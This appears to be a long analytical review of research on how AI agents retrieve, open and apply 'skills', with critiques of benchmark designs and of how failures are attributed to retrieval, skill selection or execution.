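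Zhang, Bi and colleagues report that, on two datasets, only about half of the passages that people had marked as gold were useful to a given model, and that each model did best with passages selected for it. Both results overstate the differences between models. A passage cannot count as useful if the model already knew the answer, and on one of the datasets the models knew 25% to 36% of the answers. The researchers also selected each model's passages by checking which ones led it to the right answer, then tested it on the same questions, so its good score was partly a result of the selection method. The gold passages generally came second, ahead of those selected for a different model.

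Chen and colleagues reject this argument. They argue that whether passages are sufficient to answer a question depends only on the question and the passages, regardless of which model reads them. They object that a standard based on a model's success credits the evidence for answers the model recalled from memory, and needs new measurements whenever the model changes. They tested ways of detecting insufficient evidence on invented news stories, which no model could have memorised. Four methods that relied on an answer generated by a small model did barely better than chance, scoring 0.503 to 0.520. Their own method, which uses only the question and passages, scored 0.773. This shows that a small model's answers can be a poor guide to whether the evidence is sufficient. It doesn't settle what "sufficient" should mean, because the test's labels were themselves based on the passages.

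The disagreement matters less once the purpose is clear. Whether a system should search again depends on whether its own model will succeed with the material already delivered. Comparing two agents requires a standard that stays the same for both, which a fixed reference agent can provide. If the strong model is the reference, the bundle is sufficient and all 105 failures are execution failures. With the weak model as the reference, all 105 are retrieval failures, including the strong model's 20. These opposite verdicts are each consistent, so a claim that "most failures are retrieval failures" means little without the name of the reference agent and its threshold.

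A fixed reference also takes a lot of work to maintain. Researchers need a verifier and repeated runs for every bundle they want to classify. With only ten runs, a bundle that gives the agent a true pass rate of 60% will fall below a 50% threshold about one time in six. The reference agent also becomes outdated, and if researchers replace it with a newer model that has more knowledge, bundles that used to be insufficient become sufficient even though the library is unchanged.

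Prediction could reduce the number of runs. Li, Shung and Stadie trained a 27-billion-parameter model to predict, from the evidence alone, how often the much stronger Kimi K2.6 would answer correctly. It did so about as well as Kimi K2.6 trained to predict its own success. But the training still required repeated answers from Kimi K2.6, and a long agent run takes much more compute than answering a question.

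### How much a skill leaves to the agent

With skills, the boundary between retrieval and execution also depends on how much of the work the skill's author has already done. In the flood task, the threshold guide explains the −9999 values, so an agent that leaves them in has misused adequate material. If the author had omitted that explanation, the same mistake could count as a shortage in the material. If the skill included a script that removed the rows with those values, an agent that ran it would be very unlikely to make the mistake. Only an agent that never received or opened the skill would still be likely to make it.

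In the extreme case, a skill contains a program that solves the whole task, so nearly every failure will be a failure to find or open the skill. Even with the same agents and retriever, retrieval will look decisive on a benchmark with such skills, while execution will look like the main problem on one whose skills state only general methods.

The flood skills are among the more detailed, and Liu, Ji and colleagues criticised them for nearly spelling out the solution. Su, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Retrieval Augmentation for Agentic AI*, tried to avoid this in their benchmark, SRA-Bench. It has one skill for each theorem, medical calculator, software library or similar category. A language model drafted each skill, and experts revised it to make it general, correct and free of answers to the test questions. SRA-Bench has 636 gold skills for 5,400 problems, or more than eight problems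 per skill, whereas SkillsBench has more than two gold skills per task. An agent with the right SRA-Bench skill therefore probably has more to work out, and as Su and colleagues point out, it may load a relevant skill and still be unable to apply it. For this reason, the shares of failures due to execution on the two benchmarks are not comparable.

Agents can still fail often when they have very detailed skills. When Liu and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.6 to load all the gold skills on 84 SkillsBench tasks, it passed 55.4% of runs. The gold-item test would classify the other 44.6% as execution failures. When they removed the gold skills from the library and let the agent retrieve general ones, it passed 38.4%, only three points more than with no skills. By the gold-item test, every failure in that condition involves a library gap, even if a more capable agent could have succeeded with the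 general skills.

### Relevant skills that do not fit

The gold-item and reader tests check for missing material, but a bundle can also fail because of something it contains. *SkillAligner* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) calls this skill-execution misfit. The paper compares runs of the same tasks with no skills and with the top five skills from a keyword search, using three models on household chores (ALFWorld), a simulated online shop (WebShop) and a large set of search questions. In each of the nine combinations of model and task set, between 5.8% and 17.9% of tasks changed from a pass to a failure when the agent received skills, which the paper calls a regression. More tasks, 10.2% to 26.9%, changed from a failure to a pass.

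They distinguish three kinds of misfit. A skill may conflict with the task's goal or limits, assume actions or resources that the environment doesn't offer, or clash with another skill in the bundle. One shopping task involved all three. The agent had to buy a 16-pack of apple cinnamon banana chips for less than $50. One skill sent it back to the search results after it had rejected a product, and another made it choose the same product again, so it repeated this loop six times. A third skill treated the product as fully configured after one choice, although the shop required separate choices of flavour and pack size. The skill for choosing products also ignored the price limit, and the agent bought something too expensive. The agent also failed this task without skills, so the case illustrates misfit but is not a regression.

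Li, He and colleagues had GPT-5.5 choose one main cause for each regression, based on the task, a description of the environment, the skills and the records of both runs. The table gives the percentage of regressions it assigned to each cause.

| Benchmark | Conflict with task | Conflict with environment | Conflict between skills | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 30.36 | 23.81 | 34.84 | 10.99 |
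| WebShop | 39.30 | 24.64 | 28.60 | 7.46 |
| Search questions | 46.00 | 31.67 | 22.34 | 0.00 |
| Average | 38.55 | 26.71 | 28.59 | 6.15 |

The average gives each benchmark equal weight, although the benchmarks differ greatly in size. The reported rates imply about 58 regressions on ALFWorld, 109 on WebShop and 17,000 on the search questions. If Li, He and colleagues had pooled all the cases, nearly half of the regressions would have been due to conflict with the task, close to the result in the row for search questions.

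The judge's verdicts are also doubtful. The judge was told that every case was a "skill-induced regression" and asked which mismatch caused it, which presupposes that a skill was to blame. A run can also fail by chance or through an ordinary reasoning error, and the judge could choose "other" for such cases. It is hard to believe that no run failed in these ways across some 17,000 search questions. The judge also had to name a single cause, which would hide two of the three problems in the banana-chip case. Li, He and colleagues do not report checking its verdicts against human ones. The percentages are best read as how one model sorted the cases, assuming the skills were to blame.

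It is also unclear whether misfit is a failure of retrieval or of execution. The keyword search may have delivered skills that a better retriever would have left out, or the agent may have followed instructions it should have ignored.

Li, He and colleagues also tried to remove the misfit, which gives better evidence that it does harm. Before each run, their system has a model rewrite the same five skills into a short guide that fits the task and the environment. On ALFWorld with the smallest model, this cut regressions from 17.9% to 2.2%. Average scores across all nine combinations rose from 47.1 with the original skills to 58.2 with the guide. A guide written without the skills scored 46.0, so planning ahead was not enough by itself. The retriever had delivered the same skills in both conditions, and the rewriting was supposed to add no outside facts. The bundle was therefore equally sufficient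 by the gold-item test, but agents did much better when a model had adapted it first.

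## Relevant skills that the agent never opens

Even a well-matched skill may not help if the agent doesn't open it. Suppose the bundle for the flood task includes the threshold skill. The agent reads the skill's one-line description, decides it can work out the flood levels by itself, and invents a cut-off. The retriever delivered what the task needed, and the agent didn't misapply the skill's instructions, because it never read them. The failure happened between retrieval and execution, when the agent decided which of the delivered skills to open.

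### What the agent can see

That decision usually rests on a name and a short description, as it does in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness.

Some harnesses show the agent even less. OpenAI's *Agent Skills*, a guide to skills in the Codex harness, says the initial list of skills can take up only about 2% of the model's context. If the list is too long, Codex first shortens the descriptions, and with a very large collection it may leave some skills out. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, shortens descriptions when the list is long and then drops them, according to a reply in the forum thread *Skill descriptions are truncated in initial agent context*. The thread began with a report that descriptions were cut off after 80 characters.

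A log of opened skills can't prove that an agent passed over a skill, because the harness may have left the skill off the list or cut the words that would have identified it. Ruling this out requires checking what the model's context contained.

### The same candidates, with and without a choice

Su and colleagues built SRA-Bench to measure retrieval, opening and execution separately. They mixed its 636 gold skills with 25,626 others from the web, making a library of 26,262, and tested six open models under five conditions:

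- The model gets no skills.
- The model gets the full text of the gold skills (the oracle condition).
- The model gets the full text of the top search result.
- The model sees the names and descriptions of the top 50 results and must choose one, whose full text then enters its context.
- The model sees the same 50 names and descriptions and decides for itself whether to open any.

The last condition is closest to how agents normally work. The keyword search returned at least one gold skill in its top 50 results for 84% of the tasks.

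Llama-3.3-70B scored 47.8% with no skills and 64.4% with the gold skills. Given the 50 candidates, it scored 59.2% when it had to choose one, 11.4 points above its score with no skills. When it could decide whether to open any, it scored 48.5%, a gain of 0.7 points. In that setting, it opened a skill on only 11.1% of tasks, and on none of the 1,140 programming tasks.

| Model | Tasks on which it opened a skill | Score when free to open | Score when made to choose | Difference (points) |
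|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.1% | 36.3% | 37.0% | 0.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 54.1% | 59.9% | 62.8% | 2.9 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 28.3% | 46.7% | 56.6% | 9.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 21.0% | 43.2% | 53.3% | 10.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 20.1% | 55.3% | 62.4% | 7.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 11.1% | 48.5% | 59.2% | 10.7 |

The two models that opened skills most often had the smallest gaps, which suggests that unopened skills explain much of the difference, but six models are too few to be sure. The opening rates also count only successful attempts, so a model may have tried to open some of the "unopened" skills with a malformed command.

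Giving the model more skills in full is a poor remedy. In another test, Su and colleagues always included the gold skill and added zero, two, four or eight distractors that closely resembled what the task asked for. As the number of distractors grew, scores fell sharply when the model received every skill in full, but held up better when it saw names and descriptions and chose which skills to open. Choosing what to open protects an agent from irrelevant instructions, provided that it chooses correctly.

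### Opening skills when they are relevant and needed

An agent should open skills more often when the list contains a useful one (a "gold" skill) and when it can't do the task alone. Su and colleagues tested whether agents do this, adding the stronger models GLM-5.1 and GPT-5.4. They concluded that current models open skills at similar rates whether or not a gold skill is listed, and whether or not the model needs one.

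Their own figures contradict the conclusion about presence for the strongest models. GPT-5.4 opened a skill on 36.6% of tasks when a gold skill was among the candidates and on 3.6% when none was. For GLM-5.1, the rates were 43.5% and 8.2%. The conclusion fits five of the other six models much better, with differences between the two rates ranging from −4.2 to 13.1 points.

Even the large differences may not come entirely from the model recognising the gold skill. GPT-5.4 opened skills on 74.7% of the medical calculations but only 0.4% of the logic problems, and the search was also much better at finding gold skills for the medical calculations. The model may open skills more often for some kinds of task, whether or not the gold skill is listed. Removing the gold skill from the list while keeping the same task would show whether its presence affects how often the model opens skills.

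There is clearer evidence that, overall, models don't open skills more often when they need them. Su and colleagues took tasks with a gold skill among the candidates and compared those a model had solved without skills with those it had failed. Across the eight models, the opening rate was 36.9% in both groups. GPT-5.4 opened skills slightly more often on tasks it had failed (40.2% against 34.4%), while Llama-3.1-8B did so less often (69.4% against 84.5%). The test is demanding because failure can't be known in advance, but a model with any ability to predict its failures should open skills more often on the tasks it fails.

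Models that are good at using relevant skills may also open irrelevant ones. *Skill-Use* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 53 tasks that resembled a skill's topic but didn't call for its procedure. The models that used skills best on suitable tasks tended to open them more often on these 53.

### Poor description or poor judgement?

An unopened skill can look like a failure of what the agent was given, because the agent has to judge a skill before reading it, using a description that may leave out what matters. *Skilldex* (2026), a paper on a package manager for skills, attributes unopened skills mainly to descriptions that are too short, generic or badly worded. *Skill Roulette* (Lee, Lulla and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that 26.4% of skills sampled from public GitHub repositories had no description of when to use them. It also cites an experiment with 80,000 skills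 in which retrievers became 37 to 44 points less accurate when they could not see the skills' full text. Agents normally have to choose without that text. A long list makes the choice harder, because the agent has to pick out the right description from hundreds of others.

Agents often fail to open a relevant skill even when another model, or the same model in another harness, opens it from the same description. Han and colleagues tested eight models on 177 tasks, each built around one of 79 real skills. In Claude Code, GPT-5.5 opened the relevant skill in 97% of runs and GLM-5.1 in 32%. In Codex, GLM-5.1 opened it in 71%. Once GLM-5.1 had opened a skill, it followed the instructions about equally well in both harnesses, so its failure to open skills was a separate weakness from any difficulty in following them.

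Researchers disagree about how much the harness affects whether an agent opens a skill. *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro opened almost no skills in any harness, and concludes that whether a skill is opened depends mainly on the model. Han and colleagues, however, found that the same model opened the relevant skill in 32% of runs in Claude Code and 65% in Codex. The auditing study offered 83 skills at once and used a different kind of task. If those conditions kept the model's rate near zero in every harness, a difference between harnesses would have been hard to see.

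Researchers can separate the two explanations by giving a model the same task and list of skills but asking it only to choose the relevant ones. If it still misses a skill, the description or the list is probably at fault. If it chooses the skill but doesn't open it while doing the task, the description was adequate and the model failed to act on it.

In *Lost in Implicit Routing*, Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026) ran this comparison with three open models on 82 SkillsBench tasks. The gold skills were always available, alongside up to 1,000 irrelevant ones. The table gives the average share of gold skills that the models chose or opened.

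| Irrelevant skills added | Chosen when only choosing | Opened while working |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.4% | 73.6% |
| 100 | 88.7% | 53.3% |
| 1,000 | 73.9% | 27.4% |

The long list made the gold skills harder to recognise, but the share that agents opened fell by nearly twice as much. With 1,000 irrelevant skills, agents left 72.6% of the gold skills unopened. The models could pick out at least 46.5 of those 72.6 percentage points, or nearly two thirds, when that was their only task. Agents seldom opened a wrong skill instead, and in about half of the runs they opened no skills.

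Not all of this is poor judgement. Naming a skill has no downside for a model, but an agent working on a task may have good reason not to open one. On a subset of 37 tasks, adding 1,000 irrelevant skills reduced the share of gold skills that Claude Opus 4.6 opened from 81.3% to 30.9%. It still passed 23 tasks at least once in three runs, compared with 24 before, so it apparently didn't need most of the skills it stopped opening.

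The list also affects how agents behave while they work. On ten tasks with 1,000 irrelevant skills, Liu, Chen and Zhang replaced the irrelevant entries with meaningless placeholders of about the same length. Agents then opened 63.9% of the gold skills, up from 18.6%, so the length of the list was not the main problem. Replacing only the descriptions worked about as well, although they tried that just once per task and model. Either change also makes the gold skills much easier to pick out, because only they still have readable descriptions.

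Models seem to choose skills less well when they also have to do the task. In another test on the ten tasks, agents had to plan which skills to use before starting. Their plans named 39.9% of the gold skills, compared with 70.6% when the same models only had to choose. Some agents also didn't follow their plans. On a cruise-control task, GLM-5 wrote that it would load three skills, but it opened only one of them and failed.

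An unopened skill can therefore have both causes. The agent could have recognised the skill, but a clearer list would also have made the agent more likely to open it. Having a model choose the relevant skills and showing the agent only those addresses both problems. With 1,000 irrelevant skills, this raised the share of tasks passed at least once in three runs from 38.6% to 51.6%.

That study did not vary the gold skills' own descriptions. Lee and colleagues plan to do so in an experiment with 20,400 runs across four harnesses and two models, but they have no results yet. The experiment will combine four levels of detail in the skill's name with four in its description, from an empty label to a full statement of what the skill does and when to use it. Other conditions will change the number of skills listed, the project's instructions or the wording of the task.

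Before the planned tests begin, Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 must open each target skill in 60 out of 60 runs. A skill with a 95% chance of being opened would pass that check less than 5% of the time, so if agents later open a skill less often, a poor match between skill and task is unlikely to be the cause. The plan doesn't include a condition in which models only choose a skill, without doing the task. Adding one at each level of description would show how much a better description helps a model recognize the right skill, and how much it helps an agent that is busy with a task.

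### Dividing a drop in the pass rate

None of these opening rates shows how many tasks fail because of the agent's choices. Song and Wei (2026) propose a way to calculate this in *More Skills, Worse Agents?*. They ran two older Anthropic models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on SkillsBench tasks. In one condition the library held only the task's gold skills, and in the others it held 52, 102 or 202 skills. The agent saw every skill's name and description, so no retriever was involved. With 202 skills, the pass rate was 21 percentage points lower than with the gold skills alone.

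A larger library can lower the pass rate in two ways, which Song and Wei call skill shadowing and context overhead. In skill shadowing, the agent chooses differently than it would with a smaller library, opening a distractor or nothing at all. In context overhead, it makes the same choice but then does worse, perhaps because the long list distracts it as it works.

To separate the two, sort the runs into three groups. In group G the agent opened only gold skills, in group D it opened at least one distractor, and in group N it opened nothing. Let *w*(G) be the share of runs in group G and *r*(G) the pass rate within that group, with the same notation for D and N. A subscript 0 marks the library of gold skills and a subscript 1 the full library. Every run belongs to exactly one group, so the pass rate with the full library is a weighted sum:

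*P*₁ = *w*₁(G)*r*₁(G) + *w*₁(D)*r*₁(D) + *w*₁(N)*r*₁(N).

The small library contains no distractors, so group D is empty:

*P*₀ = *w*₀(G)*r*₀(G) + *w*₀(N)*r*₀(N).

Now imagine an agent that chooses as it would with the small library, but gets the results that each choice brings with the full one. Its pass rate would be

*P*′ = *w*₀(G)*r*₁(G) + *w*₀(N)*r*₁(N).

The drop *P*₀ − *P*₁ equals (*P*₀ − *P*′) + (*P*′ − *P*₁). In the first difference, the choices stay the same and only the results change, so this is context overhead:

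*P*₀ − *P*′ = *w*₀(G)[*r*₀(G) − *r*₁(G)] + *w*₀(N)[*r*₀(N) − *r*₁(N)].

In the second, the results for each choice stay the same and only the choices change, so this is skill shadowing:

*P*′ − *P*₁ = [*w*₀(G) − *w*₁(G)]*r*₁(G) + [*w*₀(N) − *w*₁(N)]*r*₁(N) − *w*₁(D)*r*₁(D).

The figures for both models together are as follows.

| What the agent opened | Share of runs, gold skills only | Pass rate, gold skills only | Share of runs, 202 skills | Pass rate, 202 skills |
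|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only gold skills (G) | 88.0% | 52% | 52.6% | 45% |
| At least one distractor (D) | 0% | – | 8.9% | 9% |
| Nothing (N) | 12.0% | 12% | 38.5% | 7% |

With these numbers, *P*₀ = 0.88 × 0.52 + 0.12 × 0.12 = 0.47. The imaginary agent's pass rate is *P*′ = 0.88 × 0.45 + 0.12 × 0.07 = 0.40, and the pass rate with the full library is *P*₁ = 0.27. Of the 0.20 drop from *P*₀ to *P*₁, 0.07 comes from worse results for the same choice and 0.13 from changed choices.

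From the unrounded data, Song and Wei report a total drop of 0.21 (95% interval 0.15 to 0.27). They attribute 0.07 of it to context overhead (−0.13 to 0.25) and 0.14 to skill shadowing (0.06 to 0.26), which is the part due to changed choices. They conclude that choosing skills is the main bottleneck. With 52 skills, the estimates were 0.06 for context overhead and 0.03 for shadowing, so shadowing grew with the library while context overhead barely changed.

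The split depends only slightly on which change is counted first. If the change in choices is counted before the change in results, the same table gives 0.14 for changed choices and 0.06 for worse results, assuming that runs with a distractor would have passed equally often in either setting.

Group G shrank by 35.4 points, and 26.5 of those went to runs in which the agent opened no skill. "Shadowing" is therefore a misleading name for most of what happened. It suggests that the agent opened a similar skill instead of the right one, as in a task about counting coins in a Mario game, where agents opened a general skill for extracting video frames and ignored the task's own skills.

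### Two models that fail differently

Nearly all the runs in which the agent opened nothing came from Haiku. The table gives the share of each model's runs.

| What the agent opened | Haiku 4.5, gold skills only | Haiku 4.5, 202 skills | Sonnet 4.6, gold skills only | Sonnet 4.6, 202 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only gold skills | 80.9% | 29.3% | 97.5% | 81.4% |
| At least one distractor | 0% | 4.8% | 0% | 14.0% |
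| Nothing | 19.1% | 65.9% | 2.5% | 4.5% |

Haiku mostly stopped opening skills when the library grew. Sonnet kept opening them but opened the wrong one more often. A prompt to use skills might help Haiku, while Sonnet would probably gain more from clearer descriptions or fewer similar skills.

The drop also breaks down differently for the two models. Changes in which skills the agent chooses account for 0.17 of Haiku's 0.26 drop but only 0.04 of Sonnet's 0.15 drop. The other 0.11 of Sonnet's drop comes from worse results when the choice stays the same. The conclusion that choosing skills is the main bottleneck therefore holds only for Haiku.

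### Testing the assumptions

Combining the models also distorts the overall split. Among runs where the agent opened only gold skills, Haiku's pass rate fell by 9 points and Sonnet's by 11, but the combined rate fell by only 7. Haiku accounted for about half of these runs when the library was small, but less than a third when it had 202 skills. Sonnet passes more often, so its larger share of the runs with 202 skills hid part of the decline.

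Averaging each model's split, weighted by the number of tasks, gives about 0.11 for changed choices and 0.10 for worse results, so the two effects are practically equal by this calculation.

A similar problem can arise within one model, because the agent's choice of which skills to open determines which group a run falls into. When Sonnet opened no skills, it passed every run with 52 or 102 skills available and about 8 of 10 with 202. When it opened only gold skills, it passed between 51% and 58% of runs. Sonnet probably left skills closed on tasks it found easy, so these results don't show that the right skills harmed it. Because the groups contain different mixes of tasks, a change in a group's pass rate may reflect a change in its tasks. The formula divides the drop exactly, but it does not prove that either part caused the failures.

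Song and Wei kept a combination of task and model only if each of the task's skills, tested alone, raised that model's pass rate by at least four points. This left 38 of 176 combinations, 21 for Haiku and 17 for Sonnet. The drop of 21 points therefore applies to tasks where skills help, and leaving skills closed should lower pass rates less on other tasks. Some skills may also have met so low a threshold by chance. If the runs used for this selection also supplied the small-library pass rate, both that rate and the drop are too high.

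Some of the paper's counts also disagree. The shares above imply that agents opened a distractor in about 44 of the 494 runs with 202 skills, but another table lists 109 of those runs in which the agent opened a distractor first. If the higher count is right, agents chose the wrong skill much more often than the shares suggest.

Finally, the intervals are too wide to support Song and Wei's conclusion that context overhead is small. Their interval for the overhead runs from −0.13 to 0.25, which includes zero but also values larger than the whole drop. For Sonnet alone, neither effect is distinguishable from zero. More runs would narrow these intervals, but the self-selection would remain unless the researchers, rather than the agent, decided which skills to load.

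## Turning available material into a plan

Conversion is the step in which an agent turns the skills it has opened into a workable plan for the task. For example, an agent might open all three flood skills but fail at this step by treating the task as a search for unusual readings and never comparing them with the official flood stages. An agent that has the right plan but leaves the −9999 values in the table makes a mistake in execution instead.

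### Failed and inefficient conversion

Conversion fails if the agent never forms a plan that could pass. Conversion is inefficient if the agent passes but spends much more time, money or steps than necessary, for example by trying two other approaches before the one in the skill. Judging how much was necessary requires a comparison, usually with other runs that had the same material.

A step limit can cause a run to be recorded as a failure because the agent was inefficient in turning a skill into a plan. Suppose an agent takes six steps on a wrong approach, then follows the skill and finishes after 18 steps in total. It passes if the limit is 20 steps and fails if the limit is 15. A second agent follows the same skill from the start, finishes after 12 steps and passes under both limits. If all their runs went this way, the agents' pass rates would differ by 100 percentage points under the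 15-step limit and be equal under the 20-step limit.

More generally, let *S* be the number of steps an agent needs to reach a passing result, or infinity if it would never reach one. If the limit doesn't change how the agent works, its pass rate with a limit of *c* steps is P(*S* ≤ *c*). Raising the limit lets slow runs pass but not runs without a workable plan, so rerunning failures with a higher limit helps to distinguish the two. Because the pass rate depends on the limit, a comparison of two systems should use the same limit for both.

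*SkillAny* (2026) describes a real run of this kind. An agent had to count a user's commits (saved changes to code) between August and September 2022. Its skill covered the author but not the dates, so the agent scrolled back from the newest commits until it ran out of steps. A higher step limit might have let it reach 2022, but a skill that also covered dates would have made the scrolling unnecessary. *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (Dong, Gao and colleagues, 2026) points out that a skill on the right topic can also add so much work that the agent can't finish.

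### Three cases from Graph-of-Skills

Liu, Li and colleagues use three SkillsBench tasks to argue that agents differ in how well they turn the material they receive into a plan. Some of these tasks support the argument much more strongly than others.

In energy-market-pricing, an agent with the whole library and an agent with a Graph-of-Skills bundle both had relevant skills on power grids, and both passed. The first took much longer, which Liu, Li and colleagues attribute to less efficient conversion. But they also say that Graph-of-Skills saved the second agent a lot of searching. Time spent looking through 1,000 skills is part of delivery, and they give no timings that separate it from time spent planning. They scored any run that timed out as zero, so a tighter limit could have made the slower agent fail.

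Small differences can also decide whether a run passes this task. *Group of Skills* (2026) compares two other runs in which neither agent opened a skill file and both wrote much the same program. One passed, and the other failed because its total cost was 306 below the reference value and the verifier allowed a difference of only 297.

In dialogue-parser, the agent with the Graph-of-Skills bundle passed fully, while the agent with the whole library and the agent with search by meaning got partial scores. Liu, Li and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty was using the relevant skills, not finding them. That is plausible for the agent with the whole library, which opened the central skill, *dialogue_graph*, and still fell short. It doesn't apply to the agent with search by meaning, because the paper's table lists no useful skill for that run. The full pass also came from what they call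 the strongest Graph-of-Skills run, which would tend to score higher than an ordinary run.

The third case, pedestrian-traffic-counting, is probably misclassified. The agent has to count pedestrians in videos, and it scored 0.417 with Graph-of-Skills, 0.267 with the whole library and 0.041 with search by meaning. According to the text, the agent using search by meaning received related material but never turned it into a workable plan. But the table lists skills in its bundle for Google Classroom, a chemistry package, Salesforce's customer service software and a marketing tool, none of them useful.

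"Useful" in that table means that the agent used the skill, so the label alone is also consistent with failed conversion, but the skills' names suggest a retrieval miss. The library contained skills for extracting video frames and counting objects in video, since the agent with the whole library opened them. The other two runs are more likely to show a difference in conversion, because both agents used the same three core skills but their scores differed by 0.15. However, this compares only one run with another, and the agent with the whole library also had to find the skills first.

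### The same skills with stronger and weaker models

Experiments that give different models the same skills are better evidence because they involve no search. In *Evolving to Match Capabilities*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran seven models with and without skills on 607 tasks from three benchmarks. Across all the tasks, skills gave every model a small gain, with no clear pattern between strong and weak models. They then picked out 103 tasks on which skills helped stronger models clearly more than weak ones. On these, skills raised GPT-5.6 Luna's score by 31.1 points and lowered that of Gemma 4 E4B, a small open model, by 8.8, though some of that gap is due to how the tasks were selected.

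In 86% of the weak models' failed runs with skills, the agent broke a requirement that the skill stated. Some of these agents failed at conversion, for example by trying to call "xlsx", a file format, as if it were a tool, or by mistaking an example in the skill for the task itself. Others produced a nearly complete result but missed one requirement or didn't check the answer, which can happen even with a good plan. The 86% therefore covers execution failures in general, not just failed conversion.

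Yang and colleagues also had a strong model, Kimi K3, rewrite the skills using a guide to the weak models' typical failures. The average score of three weak models rose from 0.294 to 0.387. A one-sentence instruction to make the skill work for all models produced less than half that gain. When the weak models rewrote the skills themselves, the average fell to 0.271.

The rewriting shows that weak models could do more with better text, but presentation may not have been the only problem. Kimi K3 saw the task, and the guide told it to include any supporting content the task needed, so it may have done part of the planning itself. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (2026) similarly recommends that skill writers explain which conditions justify each method or setting, so that the agent has less to work out.

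### Ten ways to deliver a skill

Xu and Wu (2026), in *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged*, tested whether the form of a skill affects results. They ran 40 SkillsBench tasks three times under each of ten conditions, for a total of 1,200 runs. Seven conditions used a small model, GPT-5.4 mini, and three used a large one, GPT-5.5. To rewrite each skill, a model broke it into short instructions, and a script then arranged these as plain text or under headings. The table gives the pass rates.

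| What the agent received | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| No skill | 26.7% | – |
| Original skill | 42.5% | 64.2% |
| Original sentences, some removed | 44.2% | – |
| Plain-text rewrite | 37.5% | – |
| Rewrite under headings, by the large model | 29.2% | 55.8% |
| Rewrite under headings, by the small model | 32.5% | 50.0% |
| Selected parts of the skill | 34.2% | – |

The plain-text rewrite and the large model's rewrite under headings contain identical instructions, so any difference between them would be due to presentation alone. The version under headings did 8.3 points worse, but the 95% interval runs from 18.3 points worse to 0.8 points better. Only one of the eight comparisons that Xu and Wu tested held up after correction for multiple testing. In that comparison, which used the large model's rewrite under headings, replacing the small agent model with the large one raised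 the pass rate by 26.7 points.

Xu and Wu did not run the large model without a skill, so we can't conclude that it is better at converting skills. It may just be better at the tasks.

Time limits explain few of the failures in this study. Of the 1,200 runs, 500 passed, 647 failed and 53 timed out, so with more time at most 53 of the 700 unsuccessful runs would have passed.

The study also shows why tokens per pass is a poor measure of efficient conversion. The small model used about 47,500 tokens per attempt both with the original skill and with no skill. Dividing by the pass rates gives about 112,000 tokens per pass with the skill and 178,000 without, a difference due entirely to passing more often. To measure efficiency, researchers would have to compare successful runs of the same task. Shortening the skills by up to 54% did not reduce token use, because most of the text the agent processed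 came from its own work.

### Do skills fill gaps in knowledge?

*Demystifying Agent Skills* argues that skills help agents mostly by giving them a reliable order of steps, tools and checks ("procedural anchoring"), rather than information they don't already know.

The researchers collected an agent's earlier runs of each task, both successes and failures. They cleaned up the records to make a "workflow memory" and had a model condense the same records into a skill. They then compared 528 matched sets of three runs: one with no added material, one with the workflow memory and one with the skill. A language model read the three records in each set and chose the main way the skill had affected the run. It chose procedural anchoring in 65.7% of cases and the supply of missing knowledge in 4.5%.

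In one task, the agent had to speed up a web shop so that the checkout responded within 800 milliseconds while still calling an outside service. The agent without added material failed the test for the outside call. The agent with the workflow memory ran two requests at the same time but waited for both before sending a third, and took 915 milliseconds. The agent with the skill, which included advice to start each request as soon as the data it depended on was available, took about 712 milliseconds and passed. The agent with the workflow memory evidently knew how to run requests in parallel, so the skill mainly added a better order.

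The 65.7% is much less well supported than the example. A language model wrote the study's 238 case descriptions, which the researchers used to build a list of 12 types of success and failure. A person confirmed that the descriptions matched the runs and agreed with the model on 95.8% of the groupings. These checks are good support for the list of types but not for the 65.7%, because neither covered the model's judgements about how skills had worked.

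Those judgements seem to give skills too much credit. The model classed 61.6% of the runs with skills as successes guided by the skill, and only 0.2% as successes without its help. But 59.1% of the matched runs without added material also passed. Skills raised the pass rate by only 2.8 points (95% interval −2.3 to 8.0), so many of the "guided" successes would probably have happened anyway. The model also classed 10.4% of the runs without added material as guided by a skill. Either those labels are wrong or some of those agents had access to skills.

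The design also made it unlikely that a skill would contain a fact the agent could not find for itself. The researchers kept only tasks that the agent had sometimes passed and sometimes failed, made the skills from the agent's own runs, and told the model that wrote the skills to leave out task-specific data. By contrast, the flood skills, which people wrote, contain a web address and the meaning of a table's columns.

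A further test suggests that agents need more than a sensible order of steps. On 26 terminal tasks, agents passed 50.0% of runs with no added material, 47.7% with a short plan based only on the task's instructions, and 79.2% with a skill. The skill must have contained something useful from the earlier runs, such as which approach had worked, and that could be called either procedure or knowledge.

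The changes in the types of failure fit the anchoring account better. Failures in setting up the environment fell from 5.3% of runs without added material to 0.2% with skills, while errors in the algorithm fell only from 8.3% to 7.4%. In 10.0% of runs with skills, the agent misapplied or ignored the guidance. Timeouts rose from 1.7% with no material to 4.4% with skills and 10.6% with workflow memories. Agents apparently take longer to use long records of earlier attempts than skills drawn from the same attempts.

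The study reports that opening exactly the gold skill is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for success. This counts against the view that skills mainly fill specific gaps, because agents without the gold skill would then usually fail. A separate SkillsBench experiment increased the number of available skills from 5 to 100, always including the gold ones. The share of opened skills that were gold fell from 29.6% to 3.3%, but the pass rate rose from 36.4% to 39.3%. This is limited evidence that agents can succeed without the gold skills, because with 100 skills available they still opened between 54% and 74% of the gold ones, along with many others. Stronger evidence is that agents pass about a third of SkillsBench runs with no skills at all.

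### Skills compiled from successful runs

*Learning by Doing* (Chalef, Evans and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger evidence of gap-filling. The November 2026 study is by Zep, a company that sells the service used in the study to turn records of a model's successful runs into skills. In one experiment, the small model Qwen3-8B learned from its own runs of household chores in ALFWorld and then worked in new rooms. When its prompt included a worked example of a different kind of chore, skills raised its pass rate from 42.8% to 75.4%. On chores that involve heating an object, the rate rose from 4% to 65%. When the prompt already had an example of the right kind of chore, the overall gain was only 8.2 points. Skills helped much more when the agent had not been shown the procedure, so a gap can be a missing procedure as well as a missing fact.

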